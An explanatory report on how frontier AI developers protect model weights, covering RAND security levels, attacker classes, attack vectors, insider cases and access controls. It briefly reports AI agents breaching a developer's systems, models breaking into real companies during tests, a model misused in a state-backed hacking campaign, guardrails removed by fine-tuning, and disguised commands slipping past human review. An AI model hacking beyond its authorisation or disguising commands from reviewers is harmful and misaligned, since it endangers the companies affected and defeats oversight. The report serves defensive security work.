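# Security measures that frontier AI developers can take now to protect model weights and development systems

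## What is being protected, and what counts as a measure that can be taken now?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Securing such a company means preventing criminals, foreign governments and disloyal employees from copying its models, and from stealing from or tampering with the computers, code and accounts it uses to build new ones. Much of this is the ordinary information security that a bank or a hospital also needs. But these companies must also protect their models' weights, which are unusual because they are files of numbers that are very expensive to produce and can be copied for almost nothing.

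A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them together with billions or trillions of stored numbers, and produces new text. The stored numbers are the model's weights. They start out random, and during training a program adjusts them repeatedly, using an enormous body of text, until the output is good. The weights therefore contain everything the model has learned. The non-profit research organisation RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, counts every number that a model learns in training as a weight.

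The size of the file follows from a simple product, in which a parameter is a single weight:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. It takes up two terabytes at a higher precision of two bytes per parameter, or half a terabyte at a lower precision of half a byte. A consumer portable drive can hold the model at any of these sizes.

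Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to generate output. RAND's figures are from 2024 and cover an earlier generation of models, but they still illustrate the difference in scale. Training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens cost less than half a cent (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 once would pay for some 15 trillion tokens of output.

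The size of the weights helps the defender a little. A terabyte is small given what it cost to make, but it is much larger than a stolen password list or design document, and RAND assumed that this makes an illicit copy easier to notice and stop.

### Why a theft cannot be undone

A thief can copy a weight file exactly and leave the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can make useless by changing it, stolen weights cannot be recalled or disabled once they are on someone else's computer.

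The developer also loses its other controls once the weights are stolen. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the RAND report's lead author, notes that a company's monitoring of customer requests stops mattering when the thief runs the model independently. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights late in training, and anyone who holds the weights can undo this with a short further round of training, called fine-tuning. Nevo cited the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama model as the episode from which people learned how weak such guardrails are.

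A thief would still need computers powerful enough to run the model, some skill in machine learning, and knowledge of the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights from scratch, and RAND noted that an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

How much value a stolen model keeps over time depends on the thief's purpose. For a commercial or national rival, the value fades as newer models overtake it, though Nevo argued that a theft could still be worth years of progress. For someone who wants to do harm, the value hardly fades, because a model that can help to build a weapon can still do so after its developer has released a better one. The case for protection is weakest for models whose weights the developer has published or is about to publish, since there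 is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download. RAND left these models out of its study.

### The other assets

RAND chose to start with weights partly because they are easier to guard than knowledge of how the model works. Few people ever need to read the whole weights file, but many engineers need that knowledge, which amounts to much less data and which they carry in memory.

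A follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), addresses this harder problem. It defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, from ways of cleaning training data to tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. It reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company one year behind on methods would need about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power for the same result.

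The value of stolen weights and stolen insights depends on the thief. Stolen weights provide one model that works immediately, while a stolen training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained it before publication would not have gained a model, but would have had an advantage in building every later one. Insights can also be stolen without copying a large file. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism, which is central to the design of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

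Training code contains many of these insights. Training data is less exclusive, since developers collect much of it from public sources or buy it, and the greater worry may be what an attacker could add to it. Credentials (passwords, cryptographic keys, access tokens) matter because they give access to everything else. Computing power matters because stolen methods are of little use without it, and because whoever controls the clusters can run the models already stored there.

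Attacks on these assets also vary. Theft is taking a copy. Sabotage is altering a model or breaking the systems around it, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off. Unauthorised use is running the model without permission while the weights stay where they are, perhaps through a stolen account. A defence against one can be useless against another. For example, a cap on outgoing data may keep a terabyte from leaving, but it does not stop an intruder from bringing in a few poisoned documents.

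A company protecting its profits also has much more reason to guard against theft than to look for sabotage. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal by Nevo, points out that a backdoor that a foreign power saves for wartime costs the company nothing in peacetime.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, fits none of these categories neatly. The attacker only asks the model questions, as any customer might, and uses the answers to copy some of its abilities. RAND counted distillation as a way of stealing a model but left sabotage and the misuse of customer access out of its study, which limits what readers can conclude from its security levels.

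### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attacks in the class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Class and level | Attacker | Scale of one operation | Example | A measure that first appears at this level |
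|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying the same trick on many websites | Login with a second proof of identity besides the password |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
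| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means and far more access | A ransomware gang, or a disgruntled researcher | Software through which staff can use the weights but not easily copy them |
| OC4, SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | A state-sponsored group after commercial secrets | A limit, built into hardware, on how fast data can leave the weight store |
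| OC5, SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading power ranks highest | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except for models in public service |

An OC class describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations in a year, and reserves OC5 for a handful. Nevo compared OC4 to a country's regular army and OC5 to its special forces. The budgets for these classes are easy to misread, because a state that has already built its tools and its access to communications networks spends little extra to use them again. A defender who estimates the cost of an attack from scratch will therefore underestimate such a state.

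OC3 includes both criminal gangs, which start outside the organization with money and skill, and disgruntled researchers, who start inside with neither. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, and because in both cases the defender has to assume that the outer layer of security has already failed. SL3 therefore requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight.

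RAND based the levels on the literature and on interviews with 32 people in AI companies, the security industry and government. It called the result "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it issues no certificates. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions are accordingly more cautious at higher levels, from an SL1 system that "can likely thwart" amateurs to an SL5 system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

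"SL3" is shorthand for what a group of well-placed people thought was needed to stop a certain kind of attacker from stealing weights. A company might be at different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who built a parallel five-step scale for algorithmic insights, imagine a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. People disagree about which levels the leading developers have reached.

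### Measures for now, for later, and for the laboratory

The security levels rank measures by the attacker they stop. A company deciding what to do this month also needs to know how soon each measure could be working, and the measures fall into three groups on that basis.

Immediate measures need only existing products and a decision by management, and a company can have them running within months. One example is the hardware login key, a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to log in. The key holds a secret that it uses to prove the employee's identity only to the genuine website, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can reuse. RAND listed such keys at SL2, for sensitive interactions with the weights. They will not stop an employee who logs in with a valid key and then copies files.

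Long-lead measures, such as an isolated data centre, mostly use known methods but take years of building, ordering or hiring. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, describes a network with no external connections, inside buildings that follow the rules American intelligence agencies apply to rooms for classified work. Those rules include shielding against radio leakage and double-door entrances that prevent anyone from following a colleague in. A competent contractor could build much of this with today's methods, but not in a month, and a company that has already built an ordinary data centre cannot easily convert it.

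Other measures still need research and development, so companies cannot buy them yet. One example is a tamper-proof device that holds the weights. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that use a key on request without releasing it. RAND proposed a similar device for models, which would take in questions and return answers while keeping the weights inside. Such a device is hard to build partly because a one-terabyte weight file is about 30 billion times larger than a typical 32-byte key. A large model also runs on many processors at once, so the seal would have to enclose all of them and the links between them. Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial AI chips still fall short, and that their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

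These groups overlap, as confidential computing shows. It keeps data encrypted so that the operator of the machine processing it cannot read it. In a 2024 report, RAND listed it among urgent priorities but warned that it was harder than the others and described it as not yet ready for production. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from the AI security company Irregular, treats methods for its wide adoption as work still to be done. The agenda also notes that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. Calling a measure "immediate" describes its timing and does not imply that it is sufficient.

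RAND (2024) judged that developers could achieve most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. These included gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. RAND wrote that critical measures against the most capable attackers might take "e.g., five years", which reads more as an illustration than a forecast. It considered SL5 impossible at the time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction for protecting algorithmic insights. They think developers can probably begin on the first three levels today, but that anyone who expects to need the upper two should already be planning the buildings and staff vetting.

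Five years from 2024 is 2029, which is close to the target set by the task force behind the draft SL5 standard. The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Six months is far too short to construct a shielded building or redesign a chip, so a developer that wants the option of SL5 in 2029 has to start paying for that work before it knows whether it will need it.

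## Who would attack a frontier AI developer, and how?

How much protection a developer needs depends on who is likely to attack it and what they can do. A criminal gang may want to sell a model or demand a ransom for it. A foreign government may want the research for its own companies or spies, and an employee may want money, revenge or an advantage in their next job. But attackers with different motives can use the same routes into a system, so a defender learns more from listing those routes than from guessing at motives.

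RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to attack, in nine categories. The researchers included most of them because they found a real attack that had used them. They added a few others because most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or because several experts knew of cases that had never become public. The table below describes all 38 in plain words. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

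| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws that a company has left open although a fix exists; known flaws without a full fix; single zero-days; a large supply of zero-days |
| Stolen credentials | Tricking staff (social engineering); guessing passwords; finding exposed passwords and keys; using one account to gain wider access |
| Weakening access control | Flaws in encryption or login methods; deliberate backdoors in security products; bugs in access-control software; theft of a secret on which a whole system relies |
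| Going around the main defences | Configuration mistakes; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in |
| Attacks specific to AI | Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware; tampering with these at the supplier; prompts that make a model run code; working out weights from a model's answers; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Reaching computers that have no outside connection; reading signals that equipment gives off; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
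| Physical access | Reaching the machines directly; planting portable devices; reaching staff devices elsewhere; defeating electronic locks and cameras; opening protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Suppliers | Services and equipment the company uses; outside code built into its own; vendors that hold its information |
| People | Bribery and persuasion; extortion; placing an agent as a job candidate; leverage over the company, for instance through an investment; access that the company's leaders approve |

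### How these attacks have worked elsewhere

A vector is usually one step in a longer attack. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores its customers' passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. A fix had existed for more than two years, but the employee had not installed it. The attacker used the flaw to record the employee's keystrokes, then used the employee's password to reach sensitive company material. The attack would probably have failed at the start if LastPass had let staff reach that material only from computers the company managed and updated.

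Installing updates promptly does not protect against zero-days. RAND reports that they sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, and that the median one stays hidden from outsiders for five years after an exploit developer finds it. Several layers of defence can withstand an attacker with one or two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty may have one for every layer, including the monitoring software. Only states are likely to have that many. RAND points to a Chinese law that requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the product's maker.

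Attacks that use stolen credentials require much less skill. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber's systems purely by deceiving staff, and got past the second login check, a phone app, by persuading an employee. A hardware login key would have been much harder to bypass this way. Attacks on access control itself are rarer but can affect far more people at once. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. This did not require a failure in Google's own systems, because they relied on a secret that another company was guarding.

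Some thieves avoid the main defences by stealing a copy kept outside them. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal records of 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel on a laptop, and someone stole the laptop. An AI developer's equivalent would be a snapshot of the weights left over from training, or a copy that a researcher made for an experiment and forgot to delete. To protect the weights, a developer has to know where every copy is.

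Disconnecting a network from the outside world helps less than one might expect. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware, found over 15 years, that crossed into isolated networks on USB devices. One expert told RAND that operators who test the isolation of classified networks find about 300 unintended connections a year. An attacker can also sometimes reconstruct data from the faint electrical, radio and acoustic signals that equipment gives off. Many experts think this method is far too slow to extract a terabyte of weights, but it could be fast enough to extract the short key that decrypts them.

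Physical attacks are often mundane. At the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, thieves posing as overnight cleaners fitted computers with devices that recorded keystrokes, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Attackers can also get in through a supplier, without visiting the building. Those who took the financial details of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target first hacked a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used its access to Target's network.

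RAND explains that a foreign recruiter can pretend to be anyone and can choose a cause to suit the employee. People without experience of espionage tend to underestimate this risk because they picture an agent offering money to betray the company, which they assume most employees would refuse. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America. An AI researcher who thinks that the field is moving too fast, or that companies are too secretive, might respond to a recruiter who seemed to agree. Training staff about this risk costs little, and so does giving them a way to report odd approaches without embarrassment.

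Many of these vectors are separate routes to the same file, so a developer cannot make up for a weakness in one category by spending more on another. For example, excellent software security does not stop a supplier's technician from walking out with a disk.

The list of attack vectors is somewhat different when the target is knowledge rather than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 vectors for stealing algorithmic insights. They took most from the earlier list and added six, including former employees, people who read a screen over someone's shoulder, and people who draw an insight out of a researcher in conversation. Their experts worried most about human intelligence, the intelligence agencies' term for getting information through people. They also thought even amateurs could use several vectors, such as exposed passwords and configuration mistakes, because these depend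 more on the defender's lapses than on the attacker's skill.

### Which attackers can use which vectors

RAND asked its experts how likely each of the five attacker classes was to succeed with each vector. The experts gave first estimates, saw the combined results, and debated them in workshops. Because most of them commented on only a minority of the vectors, the published scores are a judgement of where opinion centred rather than an arithmetic mean. The researchers also overruled opinions that known cases contradicted.

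A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. The table shows ten of the 38 attack vectors, and its last row counts how many of all 38 give each class of attacker a better than 60% chance.

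| Attack vector | OC1, amateurs | OC2, professional opportunists | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | OC4, standard state operations | OC5, top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaw left open although a fix exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers' services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
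| Bribery and persuasion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent placed as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Working out weights from answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Vectors scoring 4 or 5** | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

An amateur has at most a 20% chance of finding a single zero-day (an unknown flaw) and using it to get closer to the weights. The chance is 20 to 40% for a professional opportunist, 60 to 80% for a crime syndicate, and above 80% for either class of state operation.

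These are chances for one attempt, and a well-known company faces many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, then

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five professionals each had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 67%, and at 40% each it is 92%. These figures assume independent attempts, but real attempts on one company are not fully independent, because a flaw that is absent for one attacker is absent for the rest. Even so, a company that faces professional attacks every month should not find a score of 2 reassuring.

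RAND also used the scores to help assign measures to security levels. As a rule, it placed the defence against a vector at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, so defences against single zero-days begin at SL2. Nine vectors (eight according to the accompanying text) score 1 for all of the first three classes of attacker. They include job candidates placed by attackers, leaked signals and armed break-ins. A company that worries only about criminals can reasonably leave defences against these vectors for later.

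Some of the scores deserve more trust than others. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes of attacker, but disagreed widely about physical attacks, attacks through suppliers and human intelligence. They mainly agreed that nobody knew the right scores for attacks specific to AI. RAND thought the scores were more likely to understate the danger than to overstate it, partly because many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

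### Three cases at AI companies

Three cases that came to light or reached a verdict in 2026 involve a security start-up and two engineers with legitimate access. None began with a foreign agency breaking in, but this is weak evidence about how often states try, because few state operations become public.

In late October 2026, the American start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and the government. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find and report flaws. The agents reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers,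 and internal chats about advanced AI models, according to a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It denied that Cathedral had reached customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or any weights. By its account, Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access that day and disabled the supplier's software until the supplier confirmed a fix.

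Cathedral said the episode showed a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Both companies have a commercial interest in their own version. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought that the problem was significant and common to many companies, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

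If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its models held, which matters most for protecting weights. This is less reassuring for algorithmic insights, since internal chats about advanced models may well contain some. The relevant measures are mostly routine and available now. A developer can review suppliers' security, limit each outside application to the data it needs, remove unused connections, and keep research discussions out of systems that sales tools can read.

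In the second case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on the accusation of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, TechSpot reported that month. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site ifeng, so the accusation remains unproven. A recording could capture only what people said in the room, such as plans, results and research ideas. Encryption and login keys can't prevent this, but developers can reduce the risk by regularly searching for hidden devices and holding the most sensitive discussions in a few rooms where nobody may bring electronics. RAND lists routine searches for unauthorised devices at SL3 for the places that hold weights, but boardrooms matter more for protecting insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added surveillance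 inside the company's premises to their list as a separate vector.

Only one of the three cases has reached a verdict, that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the US Justice Department, Ding began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and took thousands of pages over about a year. The files described the chips, networks and software of the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Meanwhile, he was secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft.

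Ding took designs rather than weights, and his job gave him access to them. According to the indictment, he pasted text into a note-taking program and saved it in another format before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The indictment also describes a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China. Google discovered the copying, which had gone on for a year, only in late December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing. Tighter limits on who could open the documents would have reduced what he could take. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have stopped the method he used, and automatically comparing badge records with login locations could have triggered an alert. None of these measures needs new technology, though a determined insider could still photograph a screen.

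### How AI changes the attackers

The capability scores date from 2024 and are based on the assumption that skilled people have to do the work. RAND marked seven of the 38 vectors as liable to change very quickly: social engineering, password guessing and the five attacks specific to AI. It did not include finding and using a single zero-day, but events since then suggest that it should have, because AI models have become good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

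According to a 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the average time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way of exploiting it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours now, with automation a likely cause. The commentary also cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, while doubling every eight means less than threefold. Figures from the security company CrowdStrike, summarised by The Deep View in August 2026, also suggest that attackers are moving quickly. They now go after 88% of known flaws within two days of publication, though this presumably counts only the flaws that attackers use at all, since they ignore most published flaws. Even so, a company that installs updates once a month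 is open to attack for most of the month.

For defenders, this means weaker attackers move up the scale. It matters most for the gap shown in the last line of the table above, where professional opportunists have a better than 60% chance of success with two of the 38 vectors, and crime syndicates and insiders with 13. Three of those 13 (bribery, extortion and planted devices) depend on dealing with people or entering buildings, and a better AI model does little for someone who lacks the contacts or the nerve. The other ten are mainly computer work. If AI let one professional do the work of a ten-person team, eight more vectors would become likely to succeed for that attacker, including zero-days, attacks through suppliers and flaws in machine-learning software.

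The Cathedral case is a rough test of the scores. Breaking in through a supplier's services scored 1 for amateurs and 2 for professional opportunists, and Cathedral did something like it within days. One success does not refute a score that allows for a 20 to 40% chance. A bounty programme also protected Cathedral, whereas the scores account for attackers who hold back for fear of being caught. Cathedral never showed that it had moved closer to the weights, either. But its speed is hard to reconcile with the several months that the scale allows a crime syndicate. Models have also broken in without anyone intending it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real companies three times during tests.

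States gain from AI too. In 2025 Anthropic discovered that attackers were using its model Claude in a hacking campaign, which investigators attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* reports that several of the attempts got partway into their targets. A state that already has skilled hackers gains mainly by running more operations at once with the same staff. In the formula for repeated attempts, this raises the number of attempts, n, even if the chance that each one succeeds, p, stays the same.

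Developers' own models are among the tools that attackers would most like to have. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on the day its limited release began. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as perhaps the most significant of several lapses at the company that spring. The group could use the model without obtaining its weights, so the relevant measures are controls on suppliers' accounts: short-lived access for named people, hardware login keys, and alerts for unusual account activity.

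Developers can respond to faster attacks by updating their software faster, but this doesn't help with flaws that nobody has reported. To defend against those, a developer has to reduce the amount of software that an attacker can reach. RAND made this the main theme of SL3 and quoted the security researcher Mark Dowd's remark that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". A developer can reduce this attack surface by switching off little-used services, removing unneeded code, and letting very few programs, accounts and people access the machines that hold the weights.

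## How can access to the weights be restricted?

Most measures that control who can access a model's weights come from ordinary corporate security, and a developer can start on all of them within months. The table lists eight, none of which would stop a state intelligence service by itself. The attacker class given for each measure is mostly based on the security level at which RAND first lists it.

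| Measure | What a developer needs to start | Attackers it mainly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Count and centralise the copies | A search of all storage, and cloud settings that block new copies elsewhere | OC2, professionals looking for a forgotten copy |
| Cut the number of people with access | A list of every account that can read weights, and a manager willing to remove names | OC3, insiders, and thieves using an employee's account |
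| Hardware login keys | Two keys per person, and an end to weaker ways of logging in | OC2, professionals who trick staff |
| Timed access | Software that gives every permission an end date | OC2 and OC3, thieves with stolen logins |
| Two-party authorisation | Software that holds a request until a second person agrees, and enough approvers at all hours | OC3, lone insiders |
| A log of every read | A central store that users of the weights cannot edit | OC2 and OC3, mostly by detection |
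| A hardened interface | Engineers to build tools for the common research tasks | OC3, insiders with a real need to use the model |
| An insider programme | A small team, legal advice and a way for staff to report concerns | OC3, disgruntled or recruited employees |

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Normal work produces many copies of the weights. During training, a program regularly saves a snapshot, or checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Developers then copy the finished model to every data centre that serves customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists four services through which customers use its main models: its own, and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A version for American national security users runs in two more Amazon clouds, which handle secret and top secret work.

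RAND considers it critical to centralise copies of the weights, because many other controls depend on it. A strict approval rule on one storage system does not protect a second copy on another. A developer can first search its storage for very large files and known weight formats, delete what nobody needs and move the rest to central storage. It can then set its cloud accounts to block writing weights anywhere else, as Anthropic says it has done.

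The search can miss a copy that someone has compressed, renamed or split into pieces, and it has to be repeated as new copies are made. The security blog ai.rud.is summarises Anthropic's second risk report in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to the summary, Anthropic expects protection to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

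Cutting the number of people with access to the weights is hard because so many of them have a reason for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind thinks a developer should protect its models, explains that collecting data and training a large model takes many teams. Its first line of defence is least privilege, which means people get only the access their work requires, for only as long as they need it. This rule covers buildings and computing clusters as well as files. In their approach, a dedicated team continuously checks who can reach which part of the system and how they use that access, looking for permissions to remove and for odd behaviour that might mean an outsider has tricked an employee.

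Shah and colleagues describe these as measures a developer can adopt, so their paper is better evidence of what DeepMind recommends than of what Google has in place.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that the source of a leak becomes harder to identify as more people gain access. The chance of theft also rises. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or helping a thief (the real figure is unknown). The chance that at least one person does so within a year is then 63% if 1,000 people have access and 5% if 50 do.

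Programs also have accounts that can read the weights. A server that loads a model has to do so with no human present to tap a hardware key, so it authenticates with a stored secret, and anyone who steals that secret gets the same access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April 2026. Among other results, it reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems holding weights or customer data. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts it removed or how many remain.

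For this push, Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers to security and safeguards, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had returned by early summer. Only part of this effort went into access control, but removing old permissions in a working company is slow because engineers often learn what depended on a permission only when something breaks.

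### Keys, time limits and a second approver

Hardware login keys cost tens of dollars each and work against the tricks that defeated Uber's phone-based check. When they fail, it is usually because an attacker has found a way around the key. If the help desk restores accounts by phone for employees who lose their keys, an attacker can make the same call. Malware can also steal the session token, a temporary pass that saves employees from logging in again for every action, after an employee has logged in.

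Two of the controls in Anthropic's February report make a stolen token less useful. Users of cloud accounts with special privileges have to log in again every hour, and the systems reject sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations. A token copied to a thief's home computer should therefore not work.

Developers can also use timed access, in which permission to use the weights expires after each job. If an engineer needs the weights for five hours a month but has standing access, a thief could use the engineer's stolen account to reach them during all of the roughly 730 hours in a month. Timed access cuts that period by more than 99%. It fails if people habitually request the longest period on offer, or if software renews permissions automatically. An intruder who has compromised an employee's computer can also wait until the employee next gets access.

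With two-party authorisation, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to steal the weights. In the invented example, where 50 people each have a 0.1% chance of becoming a thief in a given year, the chance that at least two do is about 0.12%, some 40 times lower than the chance that at least one does. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least two thieves is still 26%. Two-party authorisation is therefore much more effective once a developer has reduced the number of people with access.

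These figures assume that approvers read what they approve. If they approve everything without reading it, one thief can again steal the weights alone. A similar problem exists at Anthropic, where employees review commands before an AI coding tool runs them. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes this review as apparently weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Reviewers probably stop being careful because almost every command is harmless. Requests for weights are rarer and more serious, which should help, but an approver who has agreed to 200 honest requests may not check the next one carefully. A developer can test for this by occasionally submitting a request that should be refused.

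Developers can also log access to the weights, and RAND lists a basic access log at SL1. A useful log records which account read which file, from where, how much it read and who approved the access. Logs mostly help a company notice and investigate a theft, although they may also deter employees who know about them. They are useless if nobody reviews them or if the thief can edit them, so RAND adds regular human review at SL3 and hardware protection for the logs at SL4. RAND and Anthropic also recommend or use honeypots, which are decoys that no honest employee has a reason to open. For example, a company can create a fake weights file with an attractive name with little effort, then follow up with anyone who reads it.

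### One request, from asking to expiry

Suppose a model at Anthropic behaves strangely after engineers move it between two clusters, and a researcher wants to compare the two copies of the weights directly. This example is hypothetical, but its main steps come from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) and the controls in its 2026 reports.

The researcher has to use a laptop that the company manages, because the systems holding weights reject other devices. They log in with a physical key and write a justification, and a second employee then has to authorise the request at the time it is made. A good approver might ask whether comparing checksums would be enough. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does, so a program could compare the two copies without giving anyone the weights. The researcher has already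 tried this and found that the checksums differ, so they need access to find where the damage is.

Once an approver agrees, the system grants a researcher access for a limited period, perhaps an afternoon. The researcher works on a machine inside the approved network and logs in again each hour. Cloud rules block copying outside the company's perimeter, and central monitoring software checks for unusual activity. The permission expires automatically, and the researcher has to ask again for more time.

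An outsider who has only the researcher's password fails at the first step. Malware on the researcher's laptop is more dangerous, because it can wait for the approval and then act from that laptop. Anthropic tries to prevent this by letting only pre-approved software run on employees' machines. Nothing in the process reliably stops a researcher who intends to steal the file and has a plausible reason to access it.

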